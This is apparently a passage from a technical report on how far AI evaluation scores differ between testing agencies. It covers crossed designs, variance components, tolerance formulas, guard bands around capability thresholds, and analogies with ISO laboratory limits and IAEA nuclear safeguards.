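The late-2024 exercise with Llama-3.1 405B shows how misleading these error bars can be. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also reports the three institutes' scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer:

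| Institute | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the error that either the UK or the US reported for its own score. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, so parties that follow one protocol should agree more closely. But the UK could not have predicted from its own runs that another institute would score nine points higher.

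### A model with several parties

To measure the variation between parties, several of them have to test the same model on the same tasks, and each has to run every task more than once. Statisticians call this a crossed design, because it combines every party with every task. The score on a single run is then a sum of five parts:

score = average + task effect + party offset + party-by-task effect + run-to-run error

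The task effect is how much easier or harder a task is than the average task, for all parties alike. The party-by-task effect covers cases where one party gets unusually good or bad results on particular tasks. Suppose the first agency's containers have little memory and the second agency has a slow connection to the model. Over many runs, they get these success rates:

| | Task that needs much memory | Task that takes many steps | Average |
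|---|---|---|---|
| First agency | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Second agency | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The two agencies' averages match, so neither scores higher overall, but they disagree strongly about both tasks. More runs of each task wouldn't reduce these disagreements, but adding tasks would reduce their effect on the score, because the disagreements partly cancel across tasks.

If only one party runs the evaluation, nobody can separate that party's offset from the overall average, or its party-by-task effects from the task effects. If several parties each run every task only once, the party-by-task effects still can't be separated from run-to-run error.

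Suppose five agencies each run the same 100 tasks five times, and score 56%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 64%. They can estimate the variances as follows:

1. For the run-to-run variance, they average the variance within each task, as a single agency would, and then average over the agencies. Suppose this gives 0.10.
2. For the party-by-task variance, they predict each agency's success rate on each task by adding the agency's offset to the task's average. Suppose the differences between actual and predicted rates have a variance of 0.04. This includes a fifth of the run-to-run variance, or 0.02, so 0.02 is left.
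3. For the party variance, they start with the variance of the five scores, which is 0.00085. They subtract the party-by-task variance divided by 100 tasks (0.0002) and the run-to-run variance divided by 500 attempts (0.0002). This leaves 0.00045, a standard deviation of 2.1 points.
4. For the task variance, they calculate the variance of the 100 task averages and subtract a fifth of the party-by-task variance and a twenty-fifth of the run-to-run variance.

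Standard software can estimate all four components together. Estimating a component by subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, which means the data contain no evidence of that component.

With N tasks and K runs, the variance of one agency's score around the average of all agencies on these tasks is

(party variance) + (party-by-task variance) / N + (run-to-run variance) / (N × K)

In the example, the standard deviation of one agency's score is 2.9 points, but an agency that looked only at its own runs would calculate 1.4. The difference between two agencies' scores has twice the variance of a single score, so its standard deviation is 4.1 points, compared with 2.0 from run-to-run error alone.

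### Total evaluation error

Messing applies a similar method, called total evaluation error, to the choices within one evaluator's test. The evaluator first runs a small crossed pilot that combines several prompts, graders and other settings with the same items, then fits a statistical model to estimate how much variance each choice adds. To project the error of another design, the evaluator divides each variance component by the number of items, prompts, graders or repeats that design would average over.

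Messing tried this on AILuminate, a test of whether a model's answers break safety rules. Three graders each scored 141 answers from four models, eight times under each of five prompt wordings.

| Source of variance in the average score | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Graders disagree about particular answers | 16.7% |
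| Graders respond differently to the prompt wording | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording alone | Under 0.5% |
| Repeating the same request | Under 0.5% |

These shares depend on the size of the test. Variation between repeats adds a lot of variance to the score of a single answer, but very little to an average over 141 answers.

The projection shows that using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many scores. Running all five prompts and all eight repeats as well would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times the original number of scores.

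On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no grader, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so new questions were the best first use of the budget. Adding prompts still helped once the 200 questions had all been used, and with a large budget it gave about half the error of using every question with a single prompt.

Ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in the safety test and in a task of labeling political texts. Messing also reanalyzed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six scaffolds. The published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models in the ranking. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

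#### Fixed and random factors

Messing treats items and prompts as random, meaning they are samples from larger sets that the conclusion should cover. Graders and temperatures are fixed, because evaluators usually choose them deliberately. The 43.8% therefore measures how much these three graders differ, and a fourth could be much stricter than any of them. Leaving out one grader at a time changed the three grader-related sources' total share from 73% to between 68% and 83%, so no single grader explains the result.

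The framework has no term for which party runs the evaluation. A pilot run by a single team can't capture the differences between two agencies' servers, containers or code. If both agencies use the same grader, the largest variance component in the safety test no longer adds to the gap between their scores, though it can still bias both.

Agencies can add the party as another factor. They should treat it as fixed if they care only about the agencies in the pilot, and as random if they want the result to apply to future evaluators too. The same kind of projection then works for the five agencies in the example. Each change below doubles the cost:

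| Design | Typical distance from the average of all agencies |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 2.9 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 2.7 points |
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 2.5 points |
| Average of two agencies' scores | 2.1 points |

Involving a second agency helps most because the party offset is the largest component.

### What the joint exercises measured

The government network has the right members for a crossed design, but its early exercises had other goals. The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, held in 2025 with nine participants, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that its purpose was to learn about testing methods more than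 to measure the models.

| Part of the exercise | Who ran the tests | What was the same | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks and fraud | Singapore | Tasks, tools, two agent models, two grader models | The language, and the people who scored the answers |
| Hacking | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Tasks, two agent models, baseline settings | The settings that each institute then varied |

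#### Data leaks and fraud

Singapore ran 156 tasks once in each of nine languages with each agent model. Other participants translated the tasks into their languages and scored the results. Because only Singapore ran the tests, the exercise couldn't measure how much parties differ in running them.

It did produce some evidence about scoring. Singapore scored the English results, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked them. The national chapters include English figures for comparison. In Japan's chapter, Model B passes seven of 25 harmless tasks that an agent could handle carelessly (28%), while in Australia's it passes three (12%). The two chapters' other English figures for this model match or differ by one task.

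There was only one run, so this gap probably comes from the scoring. Australia attributes most of the failures to tools that didn't work. Seah and colleagues mention that some annotators insisted on a pass or fail in unclear cases, while others more readily marked them as impossible to assess.

The two grader models disagreed with the human scores in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. They were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter. Australia scored all the Mandarin results, so either the language or the habits of Australia's annotators could explain this. If two institutes had scored every language, the network could have separated the two explanations.

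#### Hacking

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that three members ran the hacking tests. They used 119 tasks from two benchmarks. The baseline was ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each member then changed different settings, such as the temperature, the prompt or the tools.

The baseline would suit the multi-party model very well if all three institutes ran it in full. But Seah and colleagues don't give the baseline scores by institute. Their statistical analysis has terms for the benchmark, task, model, temperature, token limit, prompt and tools, but none for the institute. Readers therefore can't estimate the variance between parties from the published results. A table of every mark by institute, task and attempt would be enough to estimate it.

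### Singapore and South Korea in 2026

A later exercise comes much closer to a crossed design. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes how the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine office work. Both institutes ran the same 12 scenarios ten times with each of three models, using the same grader model and criteria.

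Each institute built its own test software, partly to find out whether differences in the software affected the findings. Singapore's simulated user talked to the agent directly, while South Korea's agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and South Korea after 150 messages.

The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion for doing the task correctly. Runs that reached the limit count as failures.

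| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 38% | 42% | −3 |
| Singapore | B | 58% | 35% | +23 |
| Singapore | C | 50% | 43% | +7 |
| South Korea | A | 67% | 70% | −3 |
| South Korea | B | 68% | 67% | +2 |
| South Korea | C | 57% | 50% | +7 |

Each figure is based on 60 runs, so the gap between two figures has a standard error of up to 9 points from run-to-run variation alone. Only the 23-point gap is clearly larger than that. That gap also changed the ranking on Singapore's scenarios, where Model B came first in Singapore's runs and last in South Korea's. Singapore's scores were about 5 points higher on average, which could be chance.

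Baek and colleagues excluded the runs that reached the limit, all of which were Singapore's runs of South Korea's scenarios. Excluding these unfinished runs widens Model C's gap on those scenarios from 7 points to 15, so more than half of the 15-point gap depends on how the institutes treat such runs.

The variation between parties also depends on the measure. By the share of individual criteria met, Model B's gap on Singapore's scenarios was only 6 points, and the model came first in both institutes' runs. A run fails the stricter measure if it misses a single criterion, so small differences in behavior can cause large differences in the score. Agencies should therefore estimate the variance on the measure they will use for the decision.

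The results also appear to include a party-by-task effect. On Singapore's scenarios, Model C was both fully correct and fully safe in 23% of Singapore's runs and 27% of South Korea's. But in a scenario about welcoming new employees, the rate was 80% in South Korea's runs and at most 40% in Singapore's. The averages were close because other scenarios differed in the opposite direction.

Using one grader model removed differences between graders from the comparison, but it may not have removed all differences in grading. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the grader on 99.3% of the criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for South Korea's. Most disagreements were about how to interpret a criterion, such as whether an agent that never opened a file of secret data had handled the data safely.

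### The problem of few parties

With only two institutes, a study can show that they differ, but it says very little about how far a third would differ from them. The uncertainty depends on the number of parties. If s is the standard deviation of the scores from P parties and the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

s × √((P − 1) / b) to s × √((P − 1) / a)

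where a and b are the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution describes how much a variance estimated from a small sample can differ from the true one.

| Number of parties | Lower end of the interval | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 × the estimate | 32 × the estimate |
| 3 | 0.5 × | 6.3 × |
| 5 | 0.6 × | 2.9 × |
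| 9 | 0.7 × | 1.9 × |
| 20 | 0.8 × | 1.5 × |

The five agencies' scores in the example had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, but the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 8.4 points. Party-by-task effects and run-to-run error alone would produce 2.0 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no party offsets to offsets of about 8 points.

Even if all nine participants in the third exercise had run every test, the upper end of the interval would have been almost three times the lower end. More tasks or runs would make each party's score more precise but wouldn't add any parties. The network could invite universities and private evaluators to join. A large institute could also have several teams build the test separately. But colleagues are likely to share habits and equipment, so their results would probably understate the variation between institutes.

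### Why an estimate may not carry over

Even a precise estimate applies only to the model and benchmark the parties tested. In the Singapore–Korea exercise, the gap for Model B was 23 points on one set of scenarios and 2 on the other, although the institutes and software were the same for both.

One reason is that the effect of a fault depends on the score. The faulty host in the earlier example, which lowered a score of 62% by about six points, would lower a score of 10% by only one point. Agencies that measured their offsets on a very hard benchmark would therefore underestimate the variation on an easier one.

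The same setting can also affect models differently. In the third exercise, a higher temperature made one model worse at hacking and had little effect on the other, though Seah and colleagues identify one model as the affected one in their main analysis and the other in their summary. If two agencies used different temperatures by mistake, there could therefore be an offset between their results for one model and none for the other.

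The other variance components vary just as much. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) ran voice agents repeatedly through simulated customer service calls. Differences between tasks accounted for 33% to 47% of the variance in task completion, depending on the system, and differences between repeated trials accounted for the rest. In the earlier example of GPT-6 Astra on computer-use tasks, differences between tasks accounted for about 93%. An agency that planned its voice test from the computer-use figures would run far too few repeats.

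Bogavelli and colleagues also found that different systems had trouble with different tasks. This interaction was statistically significant in all 22 combinations of measure and subject area they analyzed, and it accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance. Party-by-task effects probably change between models for similar reasons. For example, a tight memory limit can hurt one model but not another on the same task, as in the Bayesian network task.

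Agencies should therefore repeat a small crossed pilot when they change the benchmark or test a very different model. With 50 shared tasks and two runs of each, every agency would make 100 attempts. That is too few to detect a two-point offset, but usually enough to detect a 20-point one.

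## Setting the tolerance between parties

Once several agencies have run a pilot together, they know how much one agency's score typically varies. Two of them can then calculate a tolerance before testing a new model. If they waited until they had seen the scores, each would be tempted to choose the tolerance that suited it.

### The formula

On shared tasks, the variance of the gap is twice the variance that party offsets, party-by-task effects and run-to-run error add to one score. If the gap follows a bell curve, ordinary variation keeps it within 1.96 standard deviations of zero 95% of the time:

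tolerance = 1.96 × √(2 × (party variance + (party-by-task variance) / N + (run-to-run variance) / (N × K)))

Doubling assumes that both agencies vary equally. If one varies more, they should add their two variances instead.

Suppose the usual 100 tasks are run five times each with a run-to-run variance of 0.10, and a pilot finds party offsets with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and no party-by-task effects. The tolerance is then 5.7 points, so the difference between scores of 62% and 58% needs no explanation. If only the runs varied, the tolerance would be 3.9 points, and the same 4-point difference would just exceed it.

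| What varies | Standard deviation of the gap | Tolerance | Fault caught 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs only | 2.0 points | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Runs and offsets | 2.9 points | 5.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Offsets only (unlimited runs) | 2.1 points | 4.2 points | 5.9 points |
| Runs, offsets and party-by-task effects (variance 0.02) | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Runs and separate tasks, no offsets | 5.7 points | 11.1 points | 15.8 points |

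The last column shows how far a fault must move one agency's score before the gap exceeds the tolerance 80% of the time. Smaller faults often go unnoticed. For example, the host that cut off long answers lowered a score by 6.2 points, and a tolerance of 5.7 points would catch this drop only 57% of the time. Lowering the tolerance to 4.8 points would catch it 69% of the time, but would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

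Unlimited runs would reduce the tolerance only to 4.2 points. The agencies could reach the same tolerance with five runs per task if they found the causes of their offsets and reduced the offsets' standard deviation from 1.5 points to 0.5.

The accuracy of the tolerance depends on the pilot. The five agencies in the earlier example had larger offsets and some party-by-task effects, which would give a tolerance of 8.1 points. But with only five parties, the right tolerance could be anywhere from about 5 to 23 points, so a first tolerance should be provisional.

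### The limits that laboratories use

ISO sets similar limits for physical tests. The repeatability limit applies to two results from one laboratory, and the reproducibility limit to results from two laboratories. Each limit is 2.8 times the corresponding standard deviation of a single result. The exact factor is 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, but ISO rounds it to give non-statisticians a rule of thumb.

If each agency's whole score counts as one result, the standard deviation is 1.4 points under repeatability conditions and 2.1 points under reproducibility conditions. The limits are then 4.0 and 5.8 points, which differ from the tolerances of 3.9 and 5.7 only by rounding.

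ISO also has a formula for laboratories that average several results. If R is the reproducibility limit for single results, r is the repeatability limit and each laboratory averages n results, then

largest acceptable difference = √(R² − r² × (1 − 1/n))

Each agency has made five passes through the 100 tasks. For a single pass, r is 8.9 points and R is 9.8 points, and with n = 5 the formula again gives 5.8 points. As n grows, the result approaches √(R² − r²), or 4.2 points, which is the same as the tolerance for unlimited runs.

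ISO allows two laboratories to report the mean of their results as final if the results agree, but treats all the measurements behind the difference as suspect if they don't. Two agencies should adopt the same principle, since a difference between their results doesn't show which of them made a mistake.

### Other rules for deciding whether scores agree

#### A fixed number of points

Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the setups are documented and matched, because simple error bars already cover 1 to 2 points and differences in computing resources add further variation.

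This advice is about comparing models, but two agencies could adopt 3 points as their tolerance. The rule is easy to apply and neither agency can loosen it, but it suits only some tests. In the example with offsets, 30% of comparisons would exceed 3 points even without a fault. With 1,000 tasks, five runs each and no offsets, the gap would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. A 2-point fault would then be easy to distinguish from chance, but the gap would usually stay within the tolerance.

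#### Overlapping confidence intervals

Another common rule is to accept two scores if their 95% intervals overlap. With run-to-run error alone, each interval extends 2.8 points either way, so the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 5.5 points. The correct tolerance is 3.9 points. The rule is too lenient because the two scores are unlikely to land at opposite ends of their intervals.

With offsets, 5.5 points is close to the correct tolerance of 5.7 only because two mistakes nearly cancel. The intervals leave out the offsets, which makes the tolerance too narrow, and the overlap rule makes it too wide.

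The rule becomes far more lenient if the intervals describe generalized accuracy, because each then includes task-sampling variance and extends 7.8 points either way. Two agencies could score 67% and 52% on the same 100 tasks and still have overlapping intervals, even though the choice of tasks can't explain any of the gap.

#### No significant difference

The agencies could instead test whether the gap is statistically significant and accept the scores if it isn't. But faults are harder to detect in small samples, so an agency with something to hide could pass by running fewer tasks or fewer repeats. If both agencies ran 100 tasks five times each, a test based on run-to-run error would detect the 6.2-point fault 87% of the time. If they ran 20 tasks once each, it would detect the fault about 10% of the time.

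Small samples can also hide differences between models. Wang notes that Meta's report on Llama 3 gives 95% intervals of around 7 points for individual scores. By that method, two models' scores have to differ by about 10 points to be distinguishable from sampling noise, and many of the scores compared in the report differ by less.

The tolerance formula has the same weakness, because its last two terms grow as N and K shrink. The protocol therefore has to fix the number of tasks and runs so that the tolerance is known before anyone starts.

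#### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The agencies first agree on a margin, the largest lasting gap that wouldn't matter for the decision. They then have to show that the gap between their long-run scores is smaller than this margin. In the usual version, the 90% interval around the measured gap must lie entirely inside the margin:

|gap| + 1.645 × (standard error of the gap) < margin

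With a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 2.0 points, the measured gap must be below 1.7 points to pass. Two agencies with no real difference would pass only 61% of the time. With ten runs per task instead of five, they would pass 94% of the time. If they ran 20 tasks once each, they could never pass, even with identical scores.

| Rule | Largest gap that passes, 100 tasks and 5 runs | Largest gap that passes, 20 tasks and 1 run |
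|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 3 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Overlapping 95% intervals | 5.5 points | 27.7 points |
| No significant difference | 3.9 points | 19.6 points |
| Equivalence with a 5-point margin | 1.7 points | None |

The table uses intervals and standard errors based on run-to-run error alone.

An equivalence test is appropriate when the claim is stronger than ordinary agreement. A regulator that wants to accept a private laboratory's scores in place of its own should require the laboratory to show that its results are equivalent. In routine comparisons, two careful agencies would often fail the test, so a tolerance based on a pilot is more practical.

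### The parity rule for endpoints

Artificial Analysis uses a version of "no significant difference" to decide whether an endpoint is at parity with its reference deployment. It prevents the worst abuse of this rule by giving every endpoint the same questions and number of repeats, with enough repeats to keep the intervals narrow.

An erratic endpoint can qualify as at parity because its noise widens its interval. Suppose one endpoint reaches 98% of the reference score, with a 95% interval from 96.5% to 99.5%. Another sends some requests to a faulty server and reaches 95%, with an interval from 89% to 101%. Only the second is at parity, because its interval includes 100%, even though it is the worse endpoint.

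An equivalence rule would require the whole interval to lie above a limit, such as 95%. The better endpoint would then pass and the erratic one would fail. Users could choose the limit to suit their purpose, since a 2% loss may matter in a safety test but not in a customer service product.

The parity rule also makes no allowance for ordinary differences between careful deployments. The index has only one reference for each model, so it can't show how much a second, equally careful reference would differ. With enough repeats, an endpoint would lose parity over even a harmless difference of half a percent.

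### Agreement and the verdict on a threshold

Two scores that agree within the tolerance can still both be wrong. The agencies' scores of 62% and 58% are within the tolerance, but they fall on either side of the 60% threshold, so the agencies still don't know whether the model is above it.

The verdict therefore needs its own margin. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a JCGM guide for inspectors and testing laboratories, explains how to choose one. The simplest rule compares the measured value directly with the limit. The guide calls this "shared risk" because both sides accept the consequences of mistakes. When the measured value is close to the limit, the verdict can be wrong up to half the time.

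#### Guard bands

A guard band moves the decision point away from the limit to make one kind of mistake less likely, but this makes the opposite mistake more likely. Which side of the limit to put it on is therefore a policy choice.

Speed limits have a guard band that protects the driver. If a radar device has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9% sure should write a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. For product safety requirements, inspectors often put the band on the other side of the limit, accepting an item only if its measured value is inside the limit by at least two standard uncertainties. This keeps the chance of accepting a bad item at or below 2.3%.

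In the hacking test, the agencies can use the mean of their two scores. Its standard uncertainty is 1.5 points if the threshold concerns benchmark accuracy on these 100 tasks, and 4.0 points if the threshold concerns generalized accuracy. The table shows the mean score at which the developer would have to add safeguards, with guard bands of two standard uncertainties.

| Rule | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
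|---|---|---|
| Compare the mean with the threshold directly | 60% | 60% |
| Require safeguards unless the model is clearly below 60% | 57.1% | 52.0% |
| Require safeguards only if the model is clearly above 60% | 62.9% | 68.0% |

The agencies' mean of 60% would require safeguards under the first two rules but not under the third.

The choice also affects who wants a precise test. If the developer must show that the model is clearly below the threshold, a more precise test narrows the guard band, which helps a developer whose model really is below the threshold. If the agencies must instead show that the model is clearly above the threshold, the developer benefits from a noisy test.

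As a safeguard against noisy tests, OIML describes how the parties can set a maximum uncertainty and refuse to base a verdict on any result whose uncertainty exceeds it. In one rule for checking measuring instruments, twice the standard uncertainty may be at most a third of the largest permitted error. Two AI agencies could likewise require a guard band of no more than, say, 4 points. In the example, a verdict on benchmark accuracy would meet this limit, while a verdict on generalized accuracy would need more tasks.

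A guard band also must be wider when its uncertainty is estimated from few measurements. In another of the guide's examples, a laboratory tests animals for the steroid nandrolone, which has a limit of 2.00 micrograms per liter. The laboratory wants to be 95% sure that a suspect sample exceeds the limit. It estimated its standard deviation, 0.20, from only ten samples, so it has to multiply the standard deviation by 1.83 instead of the usual 1.64. It treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 micrograms per liter or above.

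#### Shared bias

The calculation assumes that the agencies have corrected every significant bias they know about, and the guard band doesn't cover unknown biases. In the opening example, the prescribed grader lowered both scores by three points, so the mean was 60% when the true score was 63%. Under the rule that requires a clear excess, the developer would avoid safeguards, even though a corrected mean of 63% would have been just enough to require them. An anchor set with human scores can help the agencies estimate such a bias, and they should add the uncertainty of the correction to the guard band.

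### Agreed uncertainties in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A nuclear plant's operator declares how much uranium or plutonium it holds, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) remeasure some of the items. The two results never match exactly, so the inspectors need to know which differences might mean that material is missing.

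The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the uncertainty that a typical laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve with each method. These are three of its many entries:

| Measurement | Random | Systematic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on an electronic balance | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Uranium content of a pure compound, by titration | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
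| Plutonium in a waste drum, by neutron counting | 10% | 5% | 11.2% |

The IAEA's target values are goals and reference points, not requirements, but inspectors can use them to calculate a tolerance. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes a test that raises an alarm when the difference between the operator's and inspector's measurements of one item exceeds three standard deviations. If both measured uranium by titration, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.2%, so the alarm limit would be 0.6%.

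Setting the tolerance at three standard deviations instead of 1.96 reduces false alarms, which makes sense when inspectors check many items. If two AI agencies compared 20 independent pairs of scores with a 95% tolerance, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With three standard deviations, the chance would be about 5%, but the tolerance in the example would rise from 5.7 to 8.7 points.

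#### What AI evaluators can copy

The target values list random and systematic errors separately. At a 2010 meeting, some experts questioned this because a laboratory normally reports one total uncertainty. Evaluators of inspection data explained that they need both parts to calculate the uncertainty of a sum of many measurements. The experts kept the two columns and added one for the total. AI agencies need the same separation to calculate a tolerance.

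The values also come mainly from comparisons between parties. The IAEA has more than 30 years of data in which an operator and an inspector measured the same item. Its analysts calculate initial estimates from these paired measurements, and experts from laboratories, plants and national authorities then agree on the final values.

Such comparisons can reveal errors that a calculation left out. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, gives an example from measuring uranium enrichment with gamma rays. Adding up the known sources of error gave a random uncertainty of up to about 1%, but comparisons between operators and inspectors gave 2% to 4% for uranium in drums. An AI agency that adds up the effects of its prompt, servers and grader could underestimate its total variation in the same way.

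#### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a drum of uranium oxide, which stays nearly the same between two measurements, a hosted model can change between two tests, and the agencies may have no way to find out. Laboratories can also check their instruments against certified materials with known uranium content, but no model has a certified level of skill at breaking into computer systems.

The target values cover methods and materials that stay in use for years, whereas an AI tolerance depends on the model, benchmark and software and can become outdated within months. AI agencies also have only a handful of joint exercises to learn from, while the IAEA has decades of paired data.

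Many of the IAEA's errors are roughly proportional to the amount of material, so a single percentage tolerance works for both small and large items. The run-to-run variance of an AI score, however, shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%. A tolerance of 5.7 points, calculated for scores near 60%, would treat 1% and 6% as agreement, even though one agency found six times as many successes as the other. The agencies need a separate tolerance for scores near 0% or 100%.

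### Incentives to widen the tolerance

A larger stated variance gives a larger tolerance, so an agency that expects an awkward comparison has a reason to overstate its variance. Suppose the developer's laboratory takes part and claims its offsets have a standard deviation of 4 points, when the true figure is 1.5. The tolerance rises from 5.7 to 9.2 points, and the chance of catching the faulty host, which lowered scores by 6.2 points, falls from 57% to 15%.

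If the agencies exchange their individual marks, each can calculate the other's run-to-run variance instead of relying on the other's statement of it. They should estimate the party variance from their joint pilot. The protocol can also cap the tolerance, so that an agency whose results vary too much to meet the cap has to improve its setup before its scores count.

Even when a tolerance is set in good faith, a party can exploit it by staying just inside it. Suppose a government agency and a developer compare scores for 12 models. The developer's scores are 3 points lower on average, and no gap exceeds 5.7 points, so every comparison passes. But the developer benefits each time a score is near the threshold.

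Nuclear inspectors face this problem too, since an operator could take a little material from many items and stay below the alarm limit for each. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* states that the IAEA's sampling plans assume inspectors test one item at a time. Burr and colleagues add a test on the D statistic, which is the average difference between the operator's and inspector's values multiplied by the total number of items. Because random differences partly cancel in this statistic, small differences in the same direction are easier to detect.

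Run-to-run error alone would give the average gap across the 12 models a standard deviation of 0.6 points. An average of 3 points is about five times that, so there is clearly a lasting offset between the two parties' scores. The offset doesn't prove that the developer cheated, because ordinary offsets could produce a lasting gap of up to 4.2 points. But once the agencies know about it, they should find its cause or correct for it instead of continuing to tolerate it.

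The government agency and the developer can check for a lasting gap between their scores before they have 12 results by using a cumulative-sum chart, which ISO recommends for detecting a lasting shift within one laboratory. They add each new gap to a running total, counting it as positive if the agency's score is higher and negative if the developer's is. After four models with an average gap of 3 points, the total would be 12 points, three times the 4 points that run-to-run error would typically produce.

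### Keeping the tolerance up to date

The agencies should run a new pilot when they change the grader, scaffold, serving stack or benchmark, or when they test a very different model. Until they have run it, they can use the old tolerance provisionally, but they should say so when they report the scores.

A very small pilot may not be worth running. In simulations of nuclear inspections, Burr and colleagues found that four paired measurements, two from each of two inspection periods, were probably too few to estimate the uncertainty usefully. Inspectors can usually take ten measurements in each of three to five periods. The number of periods matters because a systematic error can stay constant within a period, so extra measurements in that period add little information about how the error varies. AI agencies should likewise spread their pilot over several dates and, where possible, several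 servers.

AI evaluators can also add every later comparison to the pilot data. The IAEA used to revise its target values about every ten years. *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) explains that experts now review them continuously and add new values and methods as needed. AI evaluators have even more reason to review their tolerances continuously. But they should leave out of the data any gaps caused by faults they have since fixed, because including them would widen the tolerance for the next test.

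### What to check when the gap is too large

The protocol should specify in advance what happens when two scores differ by more than the tolerance, including which score applies until the difference is resolved. In a test for dangerous skills, the higher score is the cautious choice. The protocol should also forbid the agencies from repeating the test until their scores agree, because the scores could agree by chance and leave a fault undetected.

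ISO recommends that two laboratories first check their own precision, then test each other's samples or a common one, and turn to a third laboratory if necessary. For AI agencies, it makes sense to begin with checks that need no new runs:

1. **Recalculate both scores from the individual marks.** The agencies should confirm that they included the same tasks and treated retries, refusals and unfinished attempts alike.
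2. **Regrade each other's saved answers.** If the same answers get different marks, the cause is in the grader or the scoring code.
3. **Compare the setups.** This includes the full text sent to the model, the scaffold version, the image digests, the resource limits, the endpoint and the test dates.
4. **Check each agency's own runs.** ISO allows five results from one laboratory to span up to 3.9 standard deviations, which is about 12 points for five passes through the 100 tasks. A larger spread suggests that something changed during that agency's test.
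5. **Look at the gap task by task.** A few large differences point to containers, time limits or network access. Small differences across most tasks are more likely to come from the prompt, the settings or the endpoint.
6. **Exchange setups on a subset of tasks.** Each agency runs the other's code on its own machines. If the lower score moves with the code, the fault is in the code. If it stays with the agency, the machines or the route to the model are the likelier cause.
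7. **Test a common model.** Both agencies run an open model with a trusted reference deployment, which can show whether one of them or both are off. This won't expose a fault that affects only the hosted model, so they should also send that model their check prompts.
8. **Ask a third party to run the test.** ISO also lets the parties to a contract agree on arbitration, either when they sign it or when a dispute arises. For AI agencies it is better to choose the arbitrator before the test, while neither knows which score it will have to defend.
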